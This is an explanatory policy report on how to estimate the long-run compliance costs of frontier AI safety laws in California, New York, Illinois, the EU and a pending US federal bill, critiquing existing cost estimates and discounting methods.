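# Estimating the cost of mandatory frontier AI safety requirements over long horizons

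## What do frontier AI safety laws require, and who estimates their cost?

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted one since 2024, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. The laws require developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to a government office. The American laws also require developers to publish their plans for managing these risks, and Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

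Complying with these requirements costs money. Governments have an established method, called regulatory impact analysis, for estimating what a rule will cost and achieve before they adopt it. It was developed around rules for pollution, cars and workplaces. Whether anyone has to do this analysis for an AI law depends on who wrote the requirement and its legal form. Most existing requirements were adopted through processes that don't require it.

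### The models and the duties

Developers produce a model in a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why all of these laws cover weight security. Legislators measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 25,000 chips would reach it in just under four months. The American laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but exclude giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate it.

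California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as its effective date. The enacted text, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most duties only to a "large frontier developer", which it defines as a company that has trained a model above the compute threshold and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

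New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act adopts California's definitions almost word for word, shortens the deadline for incident reports and adds a charge on developers. Illinois used the same template for SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first American state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

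The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets a compute threshold that is a tenth of the American one. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate other models as well. The Act has no revenue test. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025, whose signatories commit to writing a safety framework much like the American ones.

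The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The table gives the terms in the July 22, 2026 version.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or Commission designation | Over 10^26 |
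| Size test for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same | Same | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; no duty to publish a framework | Publish, follow, review yearly, within federal minimum rules |
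| Testing and disclosure | Risk assessments; report at each release | Same | Same | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests; technical documentation | Risk assessments; report at each release |
| Weight security | Practices for unreleased weights | Same | Same | Adequate cybersecurity for model and hardware | Practices for nonpublic weights |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | Without undue delay | 72 hours; 24 hours |
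| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | None | Yearly for large developers; for very large ones also a licensed verifier, reporting at least every 6 months |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission fines from August 2, 2026 | Framework and audit one year after enactment; verification one year after the first verifier gets a license |
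| Status, December 2026 | In force | Enacted, not yet in effect | Enacted, not yet in effect | In force | Pending; sponsors are rewriting the clause on state law |

Small differences in wording change a developer's workload. Under the three state laws, unauthorized access to model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the federal bill any unauthorized access counts, so a developer would also have to report thefts and intrusions that cause no death or injury. The federal bill also has the most scheduled requirements. Over ten years, a very large developer would go through ten audits, at least twenty verification reports and, on the default schedule, forty summaries of the risks from its internal use of its own models. Each verification report would also require a written reply within 14 days, an opinion from the verifier a week later and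 a further filing with the Commerce Department.

It is unclear whether the bill will pass. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The main dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state ones. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On November 19 the lead Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, but ten days later the full text had still not been released (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech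 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The preemption clause matters as much to a cost estimate as any duty in the table. If federal law displaces state law, part of its cost replaces money that developers would have had to spend on state compliance anyway. If federal law only sets a minimum, developers pay to meet the strictest version of each duty that any state keeps. The state laws reduce this cost somewhat. Illinois treats a developer as compliant to the extent that it meets an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, and California and New York do the same only for incident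 reports.

### Who has to produce an estimate

The agency that writes a federal regulation also estimates its cost. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, requires agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees spending and regulation. If a rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, the agency must attach an analysis of its costs and benefits and of reasonable alternatives. OMB sets out the method for this analysis in its guidance, Circular A-4.

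The FRONTIER Act would trigger this procedure. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing rules for verifiers and criteria for deciding when a changed model counts as new. The department would have to follow the ordinary public notice and comment process, and rules of that size could easily cost more than $100 million a year. But six months is a short time for a proposal, a comment period and a serious analysis, and agencies under statutory deadlines often produce thin analyses.

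The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Executive Order 12866 covers rules of general application, and a suspension order applies to one company, so nobody would have to estimate beforehand what customers would lose while the model is off. That loss could be the largest single cost in the scheme.

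The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of most bills that a full congressional committee approves. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, it also checks whether a bill imposes costs on private companies above a threshold. That threshold is $214 million for 2026, according to CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a cost estimate for a bill against foreign copying of American models. CBO applies the test separately to each of the first five years in which a mandate is in effect, so a mandate that costs $200 million every year never exceeds the threshold, even though it costs $2 billion over a decade. If a mandate does exceed the threshold, CBO reports it, but the bill can still proceed.

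In its H.R. 8283 estimate, CBO put the government's own spending at $35 million through 2031 and marked the same item "not estimated" for the ten years to 2036. It also checked for effects on the deficit in four consecutive ten-year periods from 2037 onward. It covered companies' costs in a single paragraph, defining them as any income or profit lost because of the bill and judging them to be well below the threshold, without giving a figure. That is adequate for CBO's purpose, which is to warn legislators about large mandates. But the estimate leaves out benefits, and a reader could learn little from it about what a safety requirement costs in its eighth year.

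State legislatures rely on fiscal notes, which are short statements of a bill's effect on the state's own budget. These mostly count staff, systems and enforcement, and exclude what regulated companies spend. New York will divide the operating expenses of its new AI office among large developers in pro rata shares, and Illinois will do the same. A fiscal note can therefore show a net cost near zero even though developers pay for the office. Adding the office's budget to the developers' fees would count the same dollars twice.

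A California agency that proposes a major regulation, one with an economic impact above $50 million in a year, must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment, which the state's Department of Finance reviews. The assessment covers costs to businesses and effects on jobs, investment and innovation. This procedure hardly applies to SB 53, because the legislature wrote the duties into the statute itself. In the AGORA copy of the statute, the Office of Emergency Services adopts regulations only to designate federal rules that can stand in for California's incident reports. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also review each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still fit. The statute lists five factors for that review, including simplicity and whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but cost is not one of them.

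New York differs because section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the new office adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. A New York agency that proposes a rule must normally publish a regulatory impact statement that includes the costs to those it regulates. If the office proposes a rule, its statement could be the first official state estimate of the cost of a frontier AI rule, though it would cover only the costs the rule adds to those of the statute.

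The European Commission prepares an impact assessment before it proposes major legislation, and an internal board reviews the draft. The Commission did this for the AI Act in 2021, but its proposal that year contained no duties for general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added those during negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared, and the two institutions assess their own amendments only when they think it appropriate. The Commission's original assessment therefore did not cover the part of the Act that governs frontier models.

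A voluntary accord triggers none of these procedures, however much its signatories spend. A statute that takes effect without further rules triggers only the fiscal note or CBO estimate that accompanied the bill. Interested parties then supply the cost estimates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast observed that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The figure covers state AI laws of every kind and includes no estimate of what a safety framework or an audit costs.

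### Baseline, horizon and present value

An estimate of a rule's cost compares a world with the rule to a world without it, called the baseline. A developer's compliance cost is what it spends beyond that baseline. If a company would have spent $8 million a year on safety testing anyway and the law requires it to spend $9 million, the compliance cost is $1 million a year.

The baseline for frontier AI is hard to settle because developers' voluntary practices may change. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, requiring a framework adds little compliance cost for those companies, which would need some legal review, some extra detail, and a public justification whenever the framework changes. But without the law, a company under competitive pressure might drop its framework in year four. From then on,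 the full cost and the full benefit of the framework would be due to the law. An analyst who assumes that today's voluntary practice would continue for ten years will understate both.

A law's estimated cost also depends on which other laws are assumed to be in force already. If SB 53 is in force, the RAISE Act adds a faster incident deadline, a filing every two years and a fee. Compared with having no frontier law at all, the RAISE Act costs several times as much. Both calculations are legitimate, but adding up the second kind across three states counts much of the same work three times. The state laws may also change, because Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. A careful analyst would therefore estimate costs with and without them.

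Analysts divide a developer's compliance costs into one-time and recurring costs. Writing the first framework and setting up an incident channel are one-time costs, while yearly reviews, audits, quarterly summaries and the report at each release recur. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of a requirement, such as one more audit or the step from yearly to half-yearly verification. It can differ widely from the average cost because the first audit includes the work of assembling records that later audits reuse.

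The horizon is the number of years over which the analysis counts costs and benefits. A short horizon can exclude a duty almost entirely. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification begins a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier. If the department used its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and issued a license the next day, the duty would start about 18 months after enactment, and a two-year analysis starting at enactment would include at most one verification report.

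Costs in different years need a common unit before anyone can add them. Present value supplies it by converting each future sum into today's money at a discount rate r:

PV = sum of C_t / (1 + r)^t

Here C_t is the cost in year t, and the sum runs from the present (t = 0) to the end of the horizon. Take an invented developer that pays $5 million at the start and $2 million at the end of each year, with r at 3%:

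- Two years: 5 + 2/1.03 + 2/1.03^2 = $8.8 million
- Ten years: 5 + 2/1.03 + … + 2/1.03^10 = $22.1 million

At a 7% discount rate, the two totals are $8.6 million and $19.0 million. When annual compliance costs are constant, the choice of horizon therefore affects the total far more than the choice of discount rate.

### What Circular A-4 prescribes

In September 2003, OMB issued the version of Circular A-4 that agencies used for two decades. It requires agencies to choose a period long enough to cover all the important costs and benefits of a rule, but doesn't fix the number of years. In practice, agencies have often used ten or twenty. A frontier AI rule may need a longer period because the harm it is meant to prevent may be decades away, if it comes at all. But the technology changes so fast that an estimate of compliance costs in year fifteen is close to guesswork.

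Under the 2003 circular, agencies report their results at two real (inflation-adjusted) discount rates. The 7% rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital and suits rules whose costs mainly displace investment. The 3% rate represents the rate at which consumers trade present for future consumption, which OMB derived from the long-run real yield on government debt. If a rule has important effects on future generations, an agency may add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

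By 2023 real yields had been well below 3% for years. On November 9 of that year, OMB revised the circular to set a single default discount rate of 2%. The revision dropped the routine calculation at 7% and had agencies account for displaced investment by adjusting the costs and benefits themselves. For effects in the distant future, it allowed the rate to decline over time, on the reasoning that uncertainty about future rates gives low rates more weight the further ahead one looks.

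On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, directing OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 text. The order also put agencies under a regulatory budget that counts only costs.

The change has little effect on a developer's ten-year compliance cost. In the invented example above, the total is $23.0 million at 2% and $22.1 million at 3%. The discount rate matters far more for distant benefits. If a safety requirement prevents $1 billion of damage thirty years from now, the present value of that benefit is $552 million at 2%, $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%. An agency would have led with the first figure under the 2023 version, but under the 2003 version it reports the other two. An analyst who thinks the rule affects future generations can also report an estimate at a lower rate.

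## How have governments and outside analysts calculated compliance costs?

Most estimates of compliance cost start from working time. An analyst lists the tasks that a rule creates and estimates how many hours each one takes. The analyst then multiplies by the price of an hour of labor, the number of times a year the task comes up and the number of companies that have to do it. Whatever the companies must buy comes on top:

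annual cost = H × W × F × N + P

Here H is hours per task, W the hourly cost of labor, F the frequency per year, N the number of companies and P their purchases, such as an auditor's fee, security hardware or computing power. A rule with several tasks needs a separate calculation for each. European governments call this method the standard cost model. In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to estimate the "burden hours" of the forms and surveys they impose on the public, so an agency often has an estimate of hours even when it does no other analysis.

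The inputs are hard to find. Hours mostly come from officials' judgment or from conversations with a handful of companies. Labor cost is hours multiplied by hourly cost, so errors compound. An analyst who guesses half the true value of each ends up with a quarter of the true labor cost. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 burden estimates in 2018. Rinehart (2025) summarizes the findings in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In 76 cases, the agency that made the estimate had never converted hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another overstated the time by more than 12 million hours.

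### California's privacy rules, step by step

California's assessment of its new privacy regulations has nothing to do with frontier models, but its authors published nearly every input, which makes it the clearest example of the method. The regulations belong to the California Consumer Privacy Act. One of them requires a business to write a risk assessment when it handles personal data in ways that put consumers' privacy at significant risk, for instance by selling the data. Economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and at California State University prepared the state's standardized regulatory impact assessment. Rinehart sets out how they reached their figures:

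- **Hours.** After talking to people in the industry, they put the first year's work at 120 hours per business.
- **Wage.** They used $56.40 an hour, a blend of $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers.
- **Cost per business.** 120 × $56.40 = $6,768.
- **Businesses.** The privacy act covers 52,326 businesses. The economists didn't know how many of them would need a risk assessment, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100%.
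- **First-year total.** $89 million, $177 million or $354 million.
- **Later years.** They averaged the three totals to get $207 million and assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30% of that, or $31 million to $62 million, with the higher figure in the earlier years.

The blended wage is the plain average of the three wages, which assumes that the clerk, the compliance officer and the lawyer each do 40 of the 120 hours. If lawyers did all of the work, the cost per business would be $12,073. Rinehart points out that small businesses will often hire outside specialists, and he found that cybersecurity consultants typically charge $148 an hour on contract. At that rate, the 120 hours cost $17,760. Changing only the hourly rate can therefore change the result by a factor of 2.6.

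Rinehart also objects to the averaging. He argues that if a rule applies to every business, the headline figure should assume that every business complies. His preferred estimate does this, using the official wages. But the duty applies only to businesses whose data handling creates significant risk, which weakens his objection and makes 100% an upper limit. The average isn't much better, because it gives three round percentages equal weight without evidence about which is closest.

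The economists used the same steps for a rule that lets consumers opt out when software makes important decisions about them. They assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business, and estimated a first-year total of $835 million. This total is more than four times the risk-assessment figure, but it is less well supported because the economists extrapolated the hours themselves instead of getting them from industry interviews. The largest item in the package was a cybersecurity audit requirement, which accounted for $2.0 billion of the total first-year cost of about $3.4 billion.

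The state's economists fed these costs into a model of the California economy but didn't add them up over a decade. Rinehart added them up, using a 2% discount rate, and got $4.4 billion to $7.0 billion for the risk assessments. But his inputs, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine, have a present value of about $450 million to $700 million, roughly a tenth of his total. His total for the automated-decision rule, $18 billion to $28 billion, is also ten times what its inputs give. The identical factor suggests a misplaced decimal point, which dividing his ten-year figures by ten would correct.

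Even the corrected totals are a poor guide to frontier AI costs, because they are large almost entirely due to the number of companies covered (N). If 15 frontier developers each spent $6,768, they would spend about $100,000 in total. For a rule that covers so few companies, the estimate depends on how much work each company has to do and what it has to buy.

### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

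The closest thing to an official American cost estimate for a frontier AI rule is a single sentence from 2024. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from the developers of the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defense. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to selected companies in January 2024. On September 11, it proposed to make the reports regular, in a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of rules.

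Under the proposal, a company would have to email the bureau every quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or expected to acquire a computing cluster above a certain size, within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about the company's training activities, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to reply if the bureau asked it to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

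The bureau estimated a burden of "5,000 hours per year aggregated across all new respondents", but it didn't assign a wage to those hours or publish a dollar figure. It planned to collect the reports under its existing approval for industry surveys, and it judged that the extra hours didn't require changing that approval's cost estimate. It also didn't explain how it arrived at 5,000, although the companies that had answered the January survey could have told it how long the work took.

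Rinehart gives the official estimate as 333 hours per company, but that number isn't in the notice. He divided 5,000 hours by 15 because the bureau wrote in a separate passage that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds at the time. With five companies, the result would be 1,000 hours each. He also assumes that all 15 would be "new respondents", when some had probably answered the January survey already and would only have had to report changes.

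At 333 hours a year, each company would spend about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks of one person's time. At California's blended wage, this would cost each company $18,800 a year and the industry $282,000. A full federal analysis is triggered at $100 million a year, which the industry's 5,000 hours would reach only at $20,000 an hour.

Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the department that the figure was much too low. The only dollar figure that Rinehart quotes from a critic came from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for a lawyer, the lower figure would buy about 5,700 hours,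 more than the bureau expected from all companies together. Wan's company doesn't train frontier models, and her estimate is hard to give much weight without a breakdown.

A better reason to doubt the 5,000 hours is that the bureau hadn't settled what it would ask. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that under the proposal the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. A company would soon get faster at answering the same 20 questions every quarter, but the hours could rise every year if the bureau added questions about each new danger that testers discover. The number of companies could also rise, because the bureau expected more of them to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, though it could raise the thresholds in response.

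The estimate of 5,000 hours also covers only paperwork. The proposal would have required companies to report their test results and describe their security, but it wouldn't have required any particular test or security measure. Analysts therefore can't use the estimate for laws that also require companies to run tests or adopt security measures.

The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Three days later he ordered agencies to identify what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy (Federal Register, 2025). AGORA's entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still lists the rule as a proposal. Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't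 compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Since no company has filed a quarterly report, nobody can compare the 5,000 hours with the time such reports take.

### The Future Society's estimate for the EU

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is a much fuller attempt and deals with general-purpose models directly. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published the memo in December 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over whether to regulate such models at all, and used its cost estimate to argue for stricter rules. The memo estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which the nonprofit considered the most demanding version under negotiation.

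The analysts counted three kinds of work for each new model. The first was internal evaluation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they assumed that five people would work full-time for three months. Three would be operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers paid €424,906, the highest salary the analysts found in an Anthropic job posting. The evaluation would therefore cost about €362,500. They assumed that every tenfold increase in training compute would lengthen the work by a third, to four months at 10^25 FLOP and 5.3 months at 10^26.

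For external evaluation, they assumed outside experts at $3,000 a day for ten days a month, a flat fee of €30,000, and support from 1.5 of the developer's staff. The evaluation would take one month for most models and three months at 10^26. They also assumed that a model at 10^24 would have a 10% chance of failing and needing a second evaluation, and a model at 10^26 a 90% chance, which raises the average number of evaluations from 1.1 to 1.9.

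They used a flat €360,000 per model for technical documentation and a quality management system (a company's written procedures for checking its own work). They took the figure from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated those costs for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software.

They then divided the total by the cost of building the model. In the table, the two middle figures for internal evaluation are calculated from the assumed number of months, and each total is the sum of the three items.

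| Training compute | Cost of building the model | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €507,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
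| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The arithmetic is correct, and several of the assumptions favor critics of regulation by raising the estimated cost. The five-person team is in addition to the red-teamers the companies already employed, and the salaries are based on San Francisco rates, which are two to three times European ones.

The percentages depend heavily on the cost of building the model, though. Between the smallest and the largest model, compliance cost rises by a factor of 1.7 and building cost by a factor of 33, so compliance is a smaller share of the cost for the largest model. The Future Society also charged the full purchase price of the chips to a single model, although developers reuse their chips. For GPT-4 it assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, plus networking and other hardware, and ignored the equipment's remaining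 value. If four models shared the hardware equally, the cost of building GPT-4 would fall to about €147 million and the compliance share would rise from 0.22% to 0.7%. That is still a small share, and for the items it covers, the memo's main conclusion would hold even if its estimates were quite far off.

The memo's omissions are a bigger problem. Article 28b also required cybersecurity, data governance and measures to reduce risk, but the analysts excluded most of this because they believed developers did it anyway, which is a judgment about the baseline. They also left out the cost of delay. They assume an external evaluation of a 10^26 model takes three months, or 5.7 months on average given a 90% chance of a repeat. The memo includes the cost of staff and experts for that time, but if the developer can't release the model until it passes, the delay could easily cost more than everything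 in the table.

Negotiators replaced Article 28b before the AI Act became law, so the figures aren't estimates for the duties now in force. The memo also covers one model at a time. A company that releases four covered models a year would pay up to four times the amount, though it could probably reuse its quality system.

Other estimates for the AI Act give much higher percentages. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate is for frontier models. The high and low percentages are consistent because the same cost is a smaller share of a larger project. A cost of €400,000 is 17% of a €2.4 million project and 0.02% of a €2 billion one.

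### The fiscal analysis of SB 53

When California's legislature considered SB 53, its analysts estimated what the bill would cost the state. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on August 20, 2025, lists the following:

- The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. They would handle incident reports, investigate and enforce the law.
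- The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $2.5 million on planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but couldn't give a breakdown.
- The University of California might have to run CalCompute, at an unknown cost.
- The Labor Commissioner and the courts would handle whistleblower and enforcement cases, also at an unknown cost. An hour of courtroom time costs about $1,000.

The Department of Justice's share would come to about $19 million over ten fiscal years, before discounting. This figure is calculated from the regulator's staff and pay, the same way a company would calculate its own costs.

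The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis doesn't estimate developers' compliance costs. The July 17 version of the bill, which the committee reviewed, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The committee described this requirement in its summary but didn't estimate its cost, since the state wouldn't be paying. The legislature later dropped the audits. It also moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, so the analysis's estimate for the Department of Justice applies to a version of the bill that didn't pass.

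### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart suspected that official estimates of compliance hours were too low, so in early 2025 he asked three AI chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, for estimates. He had them act as the compliance officer of a company subject to each rule and estimate the hours needed in the first year and in each later year.

| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
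|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce reports, first year | 333 (for 15 companies) | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" and that agencies may systematically underestimate them. Most of the table fits that description, especially the figures for later years, but the Commerce rule, the only one of the three aimed at frontier developers, does not. ChatGPT's answer was 16% below the official figure, Grok's was 14% above it, and only Claude's was far higher. Rinehart also calculated that official figure himself, by dividing by 15. Dividing by five would have given 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer and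 well above the other two. ChatGPT's estimate for automated decisions was also low, with even the top of its range below the official maximum.

These answers aren't evidence of what companies spend. A language model asked to play a compliance officer has no timesheets or invoices. It produces a number that would be plausible in the kind of text it was trained on, which includes consultants' marketing, trade associations' complaints and official estimates. Even when three models give similar answers, those answers aren't independent, because the developers train the models on much of the same material. The answer also depends on the kind of company assumed. All three models' answers included the caveat that the hours would vary with the company's size and existing legal staff.

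Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They interviewed those people first, then measured how well each simulation reproduced the person's attitudes and behavior. Rinehart did neither. A fair test would have the models estimate the compliance hours for a rule where researchers have already measured them, preferably a rule too recent to be in the training data, and compare the estimates with the measurements. Without such a test, if a model's answer differs from an official estimate, either one could be wrong.

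Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. They may be more useful as checklists than as measurements. Claude's estimate included staff training and technical evaluation, and Grok's covered the proposed rules section by section. An official who had forgotten to allow for training could add it, but would then have to ask companies how long it takes.

### What the estimates count and omit

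| Estimate | Result | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy assessment | $6,768 per business for the first risk assessment | Staff time at average wages | Higher rates for outside specialists; income lost if a business has to stop risky data handling |
| Commerce Department | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together | Time spent on notifications and answers | Any price for the time; purchases; the tests and security being reported |
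| The Future Society | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | Extra evaluation staff, outside experts, documentation, quality system | Safety work that it assumed developers already do; computing power for tests; delay |
| Assembly Committee on Appropriations | About $2 million a year for the Department of Justice, plus other state costs | State staff, consultants, planning of CalCompute | Everything that developers spend |
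| Rinehart's language models | 280 to 1,140 hours per company for the Commerce reports | Tasks that the models proposed | Any observation of a real company |

At California's blended wage, the Commerce reports would cost each of 15 frontier developers $18,800 a year, while The Future Society's total per model is dozens of times higher. Part of the gap comes from pay, since a researcher on €424,906 a year costs roughly €200 an hour, about four times the California wage. Most of the rest comes from scope, because Commerce counted the time needed to describe safety work, while The Future Society counted some of the work itself. An analyst who applies one rule's cost to another first has to check whether both rules require the work itself, because a rule may refer to "red-team testing" and only require developers to describe it.

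Purchased services are easy to overlook because agencies ask companies about their own staff's hours. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), for example, proposes a voluntary pilot of at least 22 *comprehension audits*, in which outside auditors interview a laboratory's staff to check whether they understand the research that AI systems have done for them. That number gives a 90% chance of finding a failure if one audit in ten would fail. The pilot would take about 150 hours of the laboratory staff's time and about 1,000 hours of the auditors', not counting the work of giving the auditors access to internal systems. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 for an eight-hour day, the auditors would cost $375,000, while the staff time would cost about $33,000 even at the researcher's salary. A survey of staff hours would therefore miss more than 90% of the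 total.

Most of these omissions make the estimates too low, but failing to subtract baseline work can make them too high. A developer that already compiles its test results for its own safety framework would have spent some of the 333 hours without any federal rule. The Commerce Department did not subtract such hours. The Future Society left out whatever it believed to be normal practice in 2023, which assumes that those practices would have continued anyway.

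## What does each kind of requirement cost a developer?

Some safety requirements cost a developer about the same amount every year, while the cost of others rises with each model it trains or each query it answers. If its traffic doubles, a developer needs about twice as much computing power for its filters, but it can keep the same safety framework.

| Requirement | Stage | What raises the cost |
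|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Training | Number of models and versions tested; length of each test |
| Weight security | Training and afterward | Strength of the attacker to be stopped; number of computing sites |
| Safety compute | Training | Size of the developer's computing budget |
| Safety case | Before release | Number of models and major changes |
| Filters and monitoring | Deployment and internal use | Number of queries |
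| Incident reporting | Any | Number of incidents, plus a standby team |
| Audit | Yearly or continuous | Depth of access; number of companies audited |

Developers and auditors publish few prices. Most available figures cover one part of the work, such as the computing bill for a single test, and an analyst has to estimate the rest from staffing and daily rates.

### Testing models during training

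A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The Future Society's figures for a 10^26 FLOP model come to about €1.05 million for internal and external evaluation, but they cover only labor, not the cost of running the model during the tests.

The computing cost of testing is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each task, times the price of an attempt, times the number of model versions tested. The price of an attempt varies widely between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) lists estimates at April 2025 prices. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The hardest level of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and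 $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1.

Tests cost far more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own and using software tools. Running nine models on the 341 mathematics tasks in *AutoformBench* (2026) cost $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. A test of a dangerous capability, such as hacking, could cost about as much if its tasks were equally long.

Most of that money went to failed attempts. They cost $57 on average, compared with $28 for successful ones, presumably because a model that can't solve a task keeps trying. In safety testing, the developer usually hopes to show that its model can't do something. A short failed attempt is weak evidence of this because the model might have succeeded with more time, so the most reassuring results cost the most to produce.

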